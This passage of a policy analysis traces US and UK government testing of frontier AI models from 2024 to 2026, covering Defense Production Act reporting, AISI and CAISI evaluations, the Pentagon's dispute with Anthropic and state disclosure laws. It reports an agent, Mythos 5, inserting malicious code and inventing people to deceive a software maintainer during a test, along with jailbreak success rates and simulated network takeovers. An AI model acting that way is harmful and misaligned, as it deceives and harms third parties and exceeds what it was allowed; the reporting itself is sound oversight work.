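The confidentiality clause is subsection (d) of the same section of the Defense Production Act. It protects information that the president considers confidential or that the company supplying it asks to keep confidential. Officials may then publish the information only if the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who willfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum penalty for willfully refusing to report is the same.

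A company could therefore keep its report from the public just by asking. Under Commerce's draft rule, it would not even have had to ask, because the department promised to treat everything it received as confidential. The exception is also narrow, since a president who wanted to tell consumers about a dangerous model would have had to find that withholding the information harmed the national defense. Because the clause is part of a statute and forbids disclosure, Commerce would also have had a strong argument for refusing FOIA requests under exemption 3.

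The clause does not mention Congress. An adjacent paragraph, on price-control records from the early 1950s, had expressly let Congress and its committees see records that the public could not. Congress deleted that paragraph as obsolete in 1992, leaving no provision for its own access to newer reports. A committee could still have demanded the AI reports, but only under its general powers.

None of this amounted to classification. The clause mainly protected the companies' business information, whether or not an enemy could have used it. It also bound only the government, so developers could still publish their own test results. The reporting duty is therefore weak evidence of displacement. The information was already private, and reporting it to Commerce gave a few more people access to it.

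It better supports a more modest version of the critics' case. A law written for AI could have required companies to publish a summary and give the sensitive details only to officials. The Defense Production Act had no such option, and Biden could not add one by executive order where the statute forbade disclosure. He could have asked Congress for a new law, but it is unclear whether or when Congress would have passed one. Defenders can fairly answer that the Act gave officials in 2024 what an AI law might have given them years later.

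### What the American and British institutes published

The US AI Safety Institute, the civilian testing body at NIST that the next administration renamed CAISI, instead got access through voluntary agreements it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It could not compel either company to provide a model, but no defense statute barred it from publishing its findings. With its British counterpart, UK AISI, it tested one model from each company before release and published a long technical report on both.

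Earlier in 2024, British testers had examined the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and passed their results to the American institute, according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post suggests that they had only shallow access. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes the results for the upgraded version as the first that the two institutes shared from parallel tests.

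Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024, and the report on it by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) appeared four weeks later. Their report on OpenAI's o1 followed on December 18, 13 days after that model's release. In both cases, the company saw the findings before release. The public could use them to judge the model only once it was on sale, too late to use them in a debate over whether to release it.

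In most of the tests, the testers gave the model a task and software tools, ran each command it proposed inside an isolated virtual machine, and returned the output so it could choose its next step. In the hacking tests, it had to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters hidden in a target system. It had ten attempts at each task, and the testers counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. They ran the same tests on models already on the market.

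The main scores below come from the two report summaries in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Brackets show the score of the best comparison model.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
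| US: improving machine-learning models, average gain | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Neither model was much more dangerous than those already available. The most notable advance was that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other tested model had solved. In biology, the American institute set multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Claude did worse than human experts on most of them, but with software tools it slightly outperformed the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences.

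The results on safeguards were more worrying. British testers took an attack prompt they had developed against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used it unchanged on the new one. The new model complied with 77.8 percent of a public set of harmful requests on the first attempt and 97.8 percent within five attempts. The attack barely reduced the model's accuracy on difficult science questions. A simple template raised compliance with harmful multi-step tasks from 12.9 to 84.4 percent. The British institute concluded that the safeguards it tested would not reliably stop a determined person.

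Officials can report that a safeguard failed without telling readers how to defeat it, as the institutes did with that finding. They named the public sets of requests they had used, explained their scoring and printed the success rates, but identified the attack methods only by labels such as "Known Attack #1". Outsiders could still use the results. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drew on them in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* to argue that AI safety had serious shortcomings.

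### What the reports left out

UK AISI withheld its biology results on both models, saying only that it was not publishing them "at this time". The American biology tests measured skill at ordinary research rather than knowledge of biological weapons, the most sensitive subject. Readers therefore learned that Claude could handle DNA sequences well, but not whether it could help someone start an epidemic.

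The o1 report had no section on safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained that they had tested an early version that did not have all the protections planned for release. That version also had faults in its use of tools, which probably lowered some scores. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the company's account of its safety tests, mentions the institutes' work but leaves out the results.

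Both reports also warn readers not to treat the results as a judgment on whether a model was safe or fit for release. The warning was reasonable because the testers had access for only a short period and ran a narrow range of tests. But NIST's summaries don't mention whether either company changed anything after seeing the findings, so the public could not tell what the tests had achieved.

Publishing the details at least let outsiders find discrepancies in the reports that they could not have found in classified ones. The o1 report gives the model's score on apprentice-level hacking tasks as 46 percent in its summary and 36 percent in its results. The upgraded Claude scored 36 percent at that level in November and 46 percent in December, when the British institute counted 13 such tasks instead of 14. These discrepancies don't alter the broad conclusions, but they are a reason to be cautious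 about scores based on so few tasks.

How much the public gained is debatable. The American institute relied heavily on public tests, which independent researchers could have run once the models were on sale. The British institute's private tasks and attack prompts added more, because outside researchers could not reproduce them. The reports also provided a check on developers, who otherwise decide which of their own results to publish.

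Experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts and advised the American institute on how difficult and realistic the tasks were. NIST still published the scores and named both agencies, which shows that intelligence officials can take part in testing without the results being kept secret. It mattered more that a civilian institute ran the tests and controlled the report.

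### The memorandum and the taskforce

Biden's national security memorandum of October 24, 2024, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), already left the most sensitive tests of AI models to security agencies. EO 14110 had called for the memorandum, and its recipients included the heads of the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. It made the US AI Safety Institute the developers' main contact in government and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified tests before release. The NSA was to build classified tests of whether models could assist cyberattacks, and the Energy Department was to lead on nuclear and radiological risks. Agencies had to share their results with the institute, subject to the rules on classified information. The memorandum also had a classified annex.

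The division made sense in terms of expertise, most clearly for nuclear risks, where testers need access to restricted data. But it meant the public would learn least about the most dangerous abilities. The institute could publish how well a model did in a student hacking competition, while the NSA's tests of more serious attacks would be secret from the start. These secret tests did not replace public ones, because no public tests of that kind existed.

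The institute set up the taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) on November 20, the day after it published the Claude report. Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders* describes the taskforce as a way to carry out the memorandum. The institute chaired it, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members as coming from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health.

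TRAINS was to develop new tests and conduct joint risk assessments in fields from biological weapons to "conventional military capabilities". NIST did not promise in its announcement to publish any of this work. A civilian agency chaired TRAINS, but most of the other members were used to working in secret, and the chair was not required to write a public version of the findings.

Civil liberties groups objected at the time, mostly to how national security agencies would use AI themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union argued that the memorandum left these agencies to police their own use of AI on people in the United States, without enough transparency or independent oversight. The administration addressed such concerns largely through a framework it published alongside the memorandum. Among other things, the framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they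 had exercised their constitutional rights, and it required extra safeguards for other high-impact uses. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, argued that accountability would speed up the agencies' adoption of AI rather than slow it.

This only partly answered the objection. The framework placed real limits on the agencies, but their own officials would supervise compliance and could waive some safeguards. The exchange also barely addressed what the public should know about companies' unreleased models. The civilian institute was publishing its results in late 2024, so there was less reason to object.

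### Revocation in January 2025

President Trump revoked EO 14110 on January 20, 2025, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. That ended the duty to report on models in training, less than a year after Commerce sent out its survey. The department had not finished its quarterly reporting rule, which would have become section 702.7 of its regulations. In July 2025, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Industrial Base Surveys* still ended at section 702.6.

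The national security framing enabled Biden to act without Congress, but it did not persuade his successor to keep the reporting duty. Because the duty rested on an executive order, another executive order could remove it, whereas a statute would have been harder to repeal. This complicates the defense of the framing as the only argument that could win officials access.

The confidentiality clause is part of the Defense Production Act, so it stayed in force after Trump revoked the order, and the reports that companies had already filed remained secret. Trump did not revoke the October memorandum on his first day, when he revoked the order. He told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. State laws later reused the threshold of 10^26 operations.

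At the federal level, the voluntary arrangements lasted longest. The testing institute continued under its new name, and by May 2026 TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies. Officials could still examine a model before release if its developer agreed, but developers were no longer under a standing order to tell them which models were coming.

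## 2025 to spring 2026: testing institutes turn to security, and armed forces become customers

The voluntary testing agreements outlasted the Biden administration, but the two institutes that ran the tests were renamed in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Meanwhile, the US Defense Department began to buy the leading companies' models. Critics feared that the testers would grow more secretive, and that a government with military plans for AI would misjudge its dangers.

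### Two new names

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the dangers the institute would study: help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and assess frontier models with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

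Kyle also insisted that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The record mostly supports both claims. UK AISI's website lists about 25 posts from the year before the renaming, and none has bias as its stated subject, so Kyle was giving up a topic on which the institute had published little or nothing. He kept a more speculative topic, telling members of Parliament in a written statement ten days later that harm might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

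Critics suspected that the new name signaled a broader change. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, regretted what looked like a pivot from "safety" to "national security". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) treated the partnership with the defense laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defense. That was a guess, since the press release mentions only assessing risks.

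Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave almost the opposite reason for renaming the American institute. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence, he said the renamed institute, CAISI, would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory".

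Lutnick and the critics of the national security framing both think officials invoke security to do things they could not otherwise justify. The critics are concerned about secrecy, whereas Lutnick was talking about regulation and gave no examples.

CAISI's duties changed less than the rhetoric did, and FedScoop found its main role "more or less the same". It would remain the companies' main contact, sign voluntary agreements and lead "unclassified evaluations" of "demonstrable risks", such as those from hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Lutnick didn't list any subjects to drop, although "demonstrable" seems aimed at people who worry about models escaping human control. He also asked the center to assess foreign models for hidden backdoors, and to help protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The second task is odd for a testing laboratory, because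 finding that an American model is dangerous would help the foreign regulators the center is supposed to resist.

### Agreements that allow classified tests

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, working with the models' developers and with agencies that understand weapons and hacking. It also asked the center to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. It told NIST, the center's parent agency, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guidance on AI risks.

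On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed agreements in 2024, now had updated ones as well. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the terms allow:

- tests before a model's release and further assessment afterwards;
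- joint research, and the exchange of information that may lead developers to improve their products voluntarily;
- the participation of evaluators from other agencies, who also advise through the TRAINS taskforce;
- testing in classified environments.

Developers also "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. If a model trained to refuse harmful requests doesn't produce a working cyberattack, testers can't tell whether it lacks the ability or is refusing. Testing it without refusals shows what someone could do with the model after stealing it or getting around its training. A military hacking unit would presumably want the same version, so it matters which other agencies take part.

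The provision for classified tests goes beyond what Lutnick had described eleven months earlier. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the center will test the models in classified environments, but NIST's wording only makes this possible. Testing for nuclear risks is a good reason to want the option, but the results would usually be secret too, because they could reveal the test questions.

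NIST also disclosed that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced, unreleased models. It did not name those models or promise to publish the results, so the public learned little more than that the tests had taken place. The center's leadership was also unsettled. Chris Fall had become director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, left the post within four days, reportedly under pressure.

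### How much support securitization had

In March 2025, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, disputed the view, held by many in the field, that this drift toward the security agencies was inevitable. He argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that it had less political support than its advocates assumed. He saw only small defense contracts, no large military purchases of AI chips and no recruitment of leading researchers. Trump spoke almost entirely about civilian risks and benefits when he presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI. The technology investors in his coalition wanted the government to spend less and stay out of their industry. Private money was already paying for progress, so the government did not need to build frontier AI as it had built the atomic bomb.

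Leicht thought confident predictions were helping to make themselves come true. AI developers could expect close ties to the government to keep out new competitors, and defense technology firms could expect contracts. Safety advocates hoped that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product might regulate a strategic one. Other organizations then strengthened the trend they thought they saw by adapting their proposals to it.

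He expected this to harm the public. Officials could dismiss outside experts for not knowing about secret capabilities, and could avoid public accountability for decisions about risk by calling them security matters. He also thought the change would be irreversible, because companies and agencies would come to have a stake in keeping it.

Three months later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick called national security a "guise", which suggests Leicht was right that the administration was not eager to treat AI as a security matter. By May 2026, however, Axios described the administration's testing policy as a sharp change from its earlier emphasis on speed. Leicht had written that an external shock might overcome the obstacles to such a change. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability that the company announced in April 2026, may have been that shock, though the timing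 alone doesn't prove it.

Leicht's argument weakens the defenders' claim that only a security justification could work, because that justification wasn't working especially well in early 2025 either. But it does not show that a civilian justification would have done better in Washington. By his own evidence, the governing coalition disliked government involvement of any kind. He believed that free-market advocates, opponents of an arms race and safety groups could combine to keep AI a civilian matter, but in 2025 that alliance was still a hope.

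### What Britain published under a security name

UK AISI published more often after "security" entered its name in February 2025. Its website lists roughly 70 posts between March 2025 and late October 2026, or about three and a half a month, compared with about two a month in the year before the renaming. A count of posts is a crude measure, since some only announce partnerships or grants, and the institute may have grown. Still, there is little sign here that the security label led to a general retreat into secrecy.

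Nor did the institute confine itself to weapons and hacking. It published studies of whether chatbots misinform voters, how models persuade people, why they flatter users and how much they speed up office work. It released software that outsiders can use to run and check tests, and described a new automated method for defeating the best-defended models' safeguards. It also reported on particular models, including these:

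| Date | Model | What UK AISI reported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release Opus 4.5 | Tests for behavior against users' or developers' intentions |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | First to complete a simulated takeover of a company network |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Second to complete one of the institute's long attack simulations |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, a Chinese model, tested with CAISI | Weaker at hacking than the leading closed American models |
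| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | More unsanctioned attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models |

The evaluation of Mythos Preview is the most striking case, because Anthropic had given the model only to selected organizations and most outsiders could not test it. AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* within two weeks of the model's announcement. The testers first gave the model standard exercises in which it had to find a hidden "flag" in a target system. It succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

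The institute then tested models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The institute also explained the limits of some of these results. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms, so the testers could not say whether the model would defeat a well-protected system. In a second simulation, of industrial equipment, it got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the machinery. Readers learned the test's length, the number of attempts and the computing budget, but did not get a usable attack.

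UK AISI also disclosed a failure of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test in July 2026 in which the institute gave seven models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

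The institute named both models and published a technical report. It admitted that some of its instructions had wrongly led the agents to think the task had no legitimate solution, and that it had not monitored the evaluation as it ran. It could easily have cited security as a reason to withhold these details, although complete silence would have been risky because outsiders had already seen some of the agents' activity.

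Even so, most of what UK AISI has learned remains private. It had tested more than 30 models in two years when it released its first overview of AI trends in December 2025. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged that it had until then "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies". Its website lists no evaluation of a particular new model for eleven months after its December 2024 report on o1. This gap began two months before the renaming, so the new name cannot fully explain it.

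The trends report provided some of the missing information as combined results. Models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from 9 percent in late 2023 to 50 percent, and testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. One attack on safeguards against biological misuse took experts about 40 times as much effort on one model as on another released six months earlier. The institute named neither model, whereas in 2024 it had published the failure rates of a named Anthropic model's safeguards. Readers therefore got less detail in this case than before.

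By contrast, the institute began to disclose more about biology. It had withheld all its biology results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but the trends report included scores from its private tests of biological knowledge. Models far surpassed people with doctorates, who scored 38 percent on these tests. Readers still cannot see the questions, and the website lists no evaluation of how much a named frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon. Withholding that seems reasonable, but it is harder to see why the public can't know which of two companies had the safeguards that took 40 times as much effort to defeat.

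The British government had its own motives for openness. Its *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet on the trends report, says officials wanted to improve public understanding and promote the institute's technical work. It also mentions close work with the National Cyber Security Centre and defense scientists. The British case shows that a testing body can work with security agencies, accept models without safeguards and still publish named results within weeks, but it leaves open how much the institute would have published if ministers had never adopted the security label.

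### The Pentagon as a customer

American critics also complained that the government that examines models for danger buys them for war, a concern that Britain's record does not resolve. In mid-2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described a close relationship between the military and these companies, based on records that The Intercept, a news site, had sued to obtain.

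By 2026 the department was using Anthropic's Claude for classified work. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26.

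Hegseth responded on March 3 by formally determining that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. The determination relied on a law that Congress wrote to protect federal systems from compromised suppliers, but Hegseth used it against an American company after a dispute over contract terms.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. A federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked one of them in March. Judge Rita Lin ruled that designation unlawful in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She wrote that an empty appeal to national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which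 did not suggest a real fear of sabotage.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on the other designation. It found, by two votes to one, that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the two rulings concern different legal grounds, so the second did not overturn the first. The industry association CCIA objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the judges had widened the meaning of a supply chain risk and left contractors uncertain.

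The department had meanwhile turned to other suppliers. Vincent (2026) also reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was deploying frontier models tuned for military use.

Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy on June 5, 2026, with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced Biden's memorandum of October 2024. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Trump told security agencies to adopt AI faster and to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with his policy. No supplier may disable or materially change a system in military use without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump also ordered a revision of the rules on autonomous weapons.

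Two former officials assess the memorandum in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, previously the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, says that Biden's approach sent frontier model testing through a civilian standards body, whereas Trump's brings it inside the security agencies and makes it a condition of the contract. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Defense Department, sees more continuity than change but doubts that people will trust this White House to apply its own safeguards. The civil liberties group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

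### Whether military buyers test better or worse

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) gives the fullest argument that the national security framing lowers safety standards. It begins with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found the analysis of technological risk. Starr distinguished the experts' job of estimating how likely a technology is to cause harm from society's job of deciding, through its representatives, how much harm it will accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life.

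Nobody has set such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that companies and AI safety organizations have substituted their own limits, and have used talk of an arms race with China to justify accepting more risk. These groups also test how well a model does on general tasks, when a military engineer needs to know how often a particular system will fail in a particular use.

Engineering standards set four "safety integrity levels" for protective systems. A system at the lowest level may fail at most 10 percent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest at most 0.01 percent. The attack prompt that British testers used on Claude in 2024 defeated its safeguards far more often than even the lowest level would allow. The comparison is rough because engineers usually calculate these levels for accidental faults and the testers were trying to cause failures, though an enemy would do the same.

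Khlaaf and West observe that corporate confidentiality hides how developers build and test a model, and military classification hides how the armed forces use it. They cite the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, which tested general capabilities before it was replaced by a rapid experimentation unit that disclosed little about its methods.

Part of their argument is now out of date. In April 2025 they doubted that AI had much proven military value and treated several dangerous capabilities as speculative, but a year later Mythos Preview was taking over simulated networks. They also make the nuclear precedent sound more democratic than it was, since the Atomic Energy Commission kept so much from the public. Their distinction between ability and dependability has held up much better. In the British test, the agent that invented people to deceive a software maintainer was highly capable,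 but nobody had asked it to do that.

Users with much at stake may test harder, since a soldier whose life depends on a system has more reason to find its faults than an official writing a report. NSPM-11 gives this argument some support by requiring fielded AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and Nguyen describes plans for independent evaluation, a dedicated test range and monitoring of systems in use. But Khlaaf and West give the counterexample of the Israeli forces, which used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly. Armed forces may test carefully in peacetime but still take shortcuts in war.

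Military testing would also leave most of the public's questions unanswered. An army wants to know whether a model will obey its commanders and withstand enemy interference. It has less reason to test whether the model helps someone make a pathogen or gives patients bad advice, and it has good reason to keep any faults it finds secret from its enemies.

The strongest evidence of a conflict of interest is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. One federal judge found that officials had used national security as a pretext for punishing a supplier. Another court upheld a related measure, but the threat is still clear to any company that wants military contracts. Such a company might hesitate to refuse the government access to a model, or to complain about what officials do with it.

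The more serious fears are that testers will soften a finding to protect a purchase, or give an offensive hacking unit a model they received without safeguards for evaluation. No contract, ruling or official statement described here shows either happening, though secrecy would make both hard to discover. There is some evidence that the testers and the buyers act separately. In May 2026, two months after the Pentagon declared Claude a security risk, the Commerce Department confirmed that its own testing partnership with Anthropic was still running.

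## 2025 and 2026: disclosure laws passed without a national security rationale

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that require AI developers to disclose information, on grounds of public safety and transparency. The European Union had already begun to apply a law of its own. Defenders of the security channel often concede that it is secretive but argue that Washington would have accepted no other kind of oversight. These laws are the best available test of that argument.

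### The argument that only security could work

Congress has passed no general AI law. In February 2025, Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported that members had introduced few AI bills, and none of the main ones to authorize or rename the US AI Safety Institute. That month, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and the institute's staff were not invited to the summit. According to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), the administration then targeted the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. Innovation, competition and national security were driving the administration's AI policy, and of these only national security gave officials much reason to examine a model before release.

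The institute survived as CAISI, with security threats as its main concern. The defenders argue that it survived because of that change. Without the security argument, they say, the federal government would have lost its only regular access to unreleased models, and the public would have gained nothing.

Several writers hold versions of this view. Anton Leicht described it in early 2025 as a strategy of safety advocates, and opposed it. By August 2026, he judged in *Locked Down* that the case for securitization was "too persuasive on the elite politics to tackle head-on". In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), Arnold proposed treating the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Arnold is a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, but he thought the national security framing might win over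 enough defense-minded lawmakers. Georgetown's CSET made the milder case that comprehensive legislation might be years away, while security agencies could already help companies under existing powers.

None of them quite claims that security was the only route. Arnold thought the mandatory transparency rules proposed by Anthropic's chief executive might be politically viable, but objected that they would not stop Chinese spies. CSET also wanted Congress to require public disclosure. *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, an essay published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional after the 2024 election, argued that Republicans had come to see AI safety as a progressive cultural cause because Biden's officials had tied it to bias, the environment and much else. It made no prediction, but argued that advocates could persuade Republicans to support a narrow, technical effort on major risks. A public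 safety law could be just as narrow.

The institute's survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the security label may have helped but was not the institute's only support. Axios' sources said that the Republican senators Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran were resisting cuts to the institute in February 2025, four months before it was renamed. Leicht attributes the center's later return to favor largely to its competence.

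### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In a signing statement quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented it as a blueprint for other states while the country lacked a comprehensive federal framework.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives public trust, accountability and safety as its reasons. Legislators found that the major developers already published safety policies voluntarily, but not consistently enough to protect the public. The words "national security" appear only in provisions that allow someone to redact a document, omit information from a report or consider carefully before sharing it.

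California's law addresses much the same dangers that worry the security agencies. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from control. California therefore adopted only part of the national security framing, citing similar threats but giving the work to its Office of Emergency Services and attorney general.

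The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from Biden's order, and counts any later fine-tuning towards the total. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a framework, and follow it, on how they test for catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models, use outside evaluators and decide on release;
- publish a report no later than a new model's release, with summaries of their risk assessments and the results;
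- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing;
- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

California requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. They must report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model only if it results in death or injury. Other incidents must involve harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless a test was designed to provoke the deception. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no known injuries, so OpenAI may not have had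 to report it to California unless the deception clause applied.

Much of what the state receives also stays secret. Incident reports, summaries about internal use and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries. Officials may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Starting in January 2027, the public will get a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about incidents. If only one or two occur in a year, the report may contain little information.

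California's legislators justified these exemptions by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident, so a legislature can evidently choose secrecy without an intelligence agency's involvement.

A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the unredacted original for five years. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. This rule is better than its federal counterpart, because a FOIA requester usually has to sue to get that description.

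The published documents vary in quality. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in cursory, general terms. California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide.

### New York and Illinois

The original bill for New York's RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists the final maximums as $1 million and $3 million.

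From January 1, 2027, New York will require developers to publish largely the same documents as California does. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or having good reason to believe so. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive these reports and quarterly confidential summaries of risks from internal use. Starting in 2028, it will publish combined incident data. Unlike California's emergency office, it can write rules that require further reporting or publication, so New York could in principle demand better documents. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies very closely.

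Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* presents it as a response to catastrophic risks and says developers must report incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours. From 2028, each large developer must also hire an auditor every year who has expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the company. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

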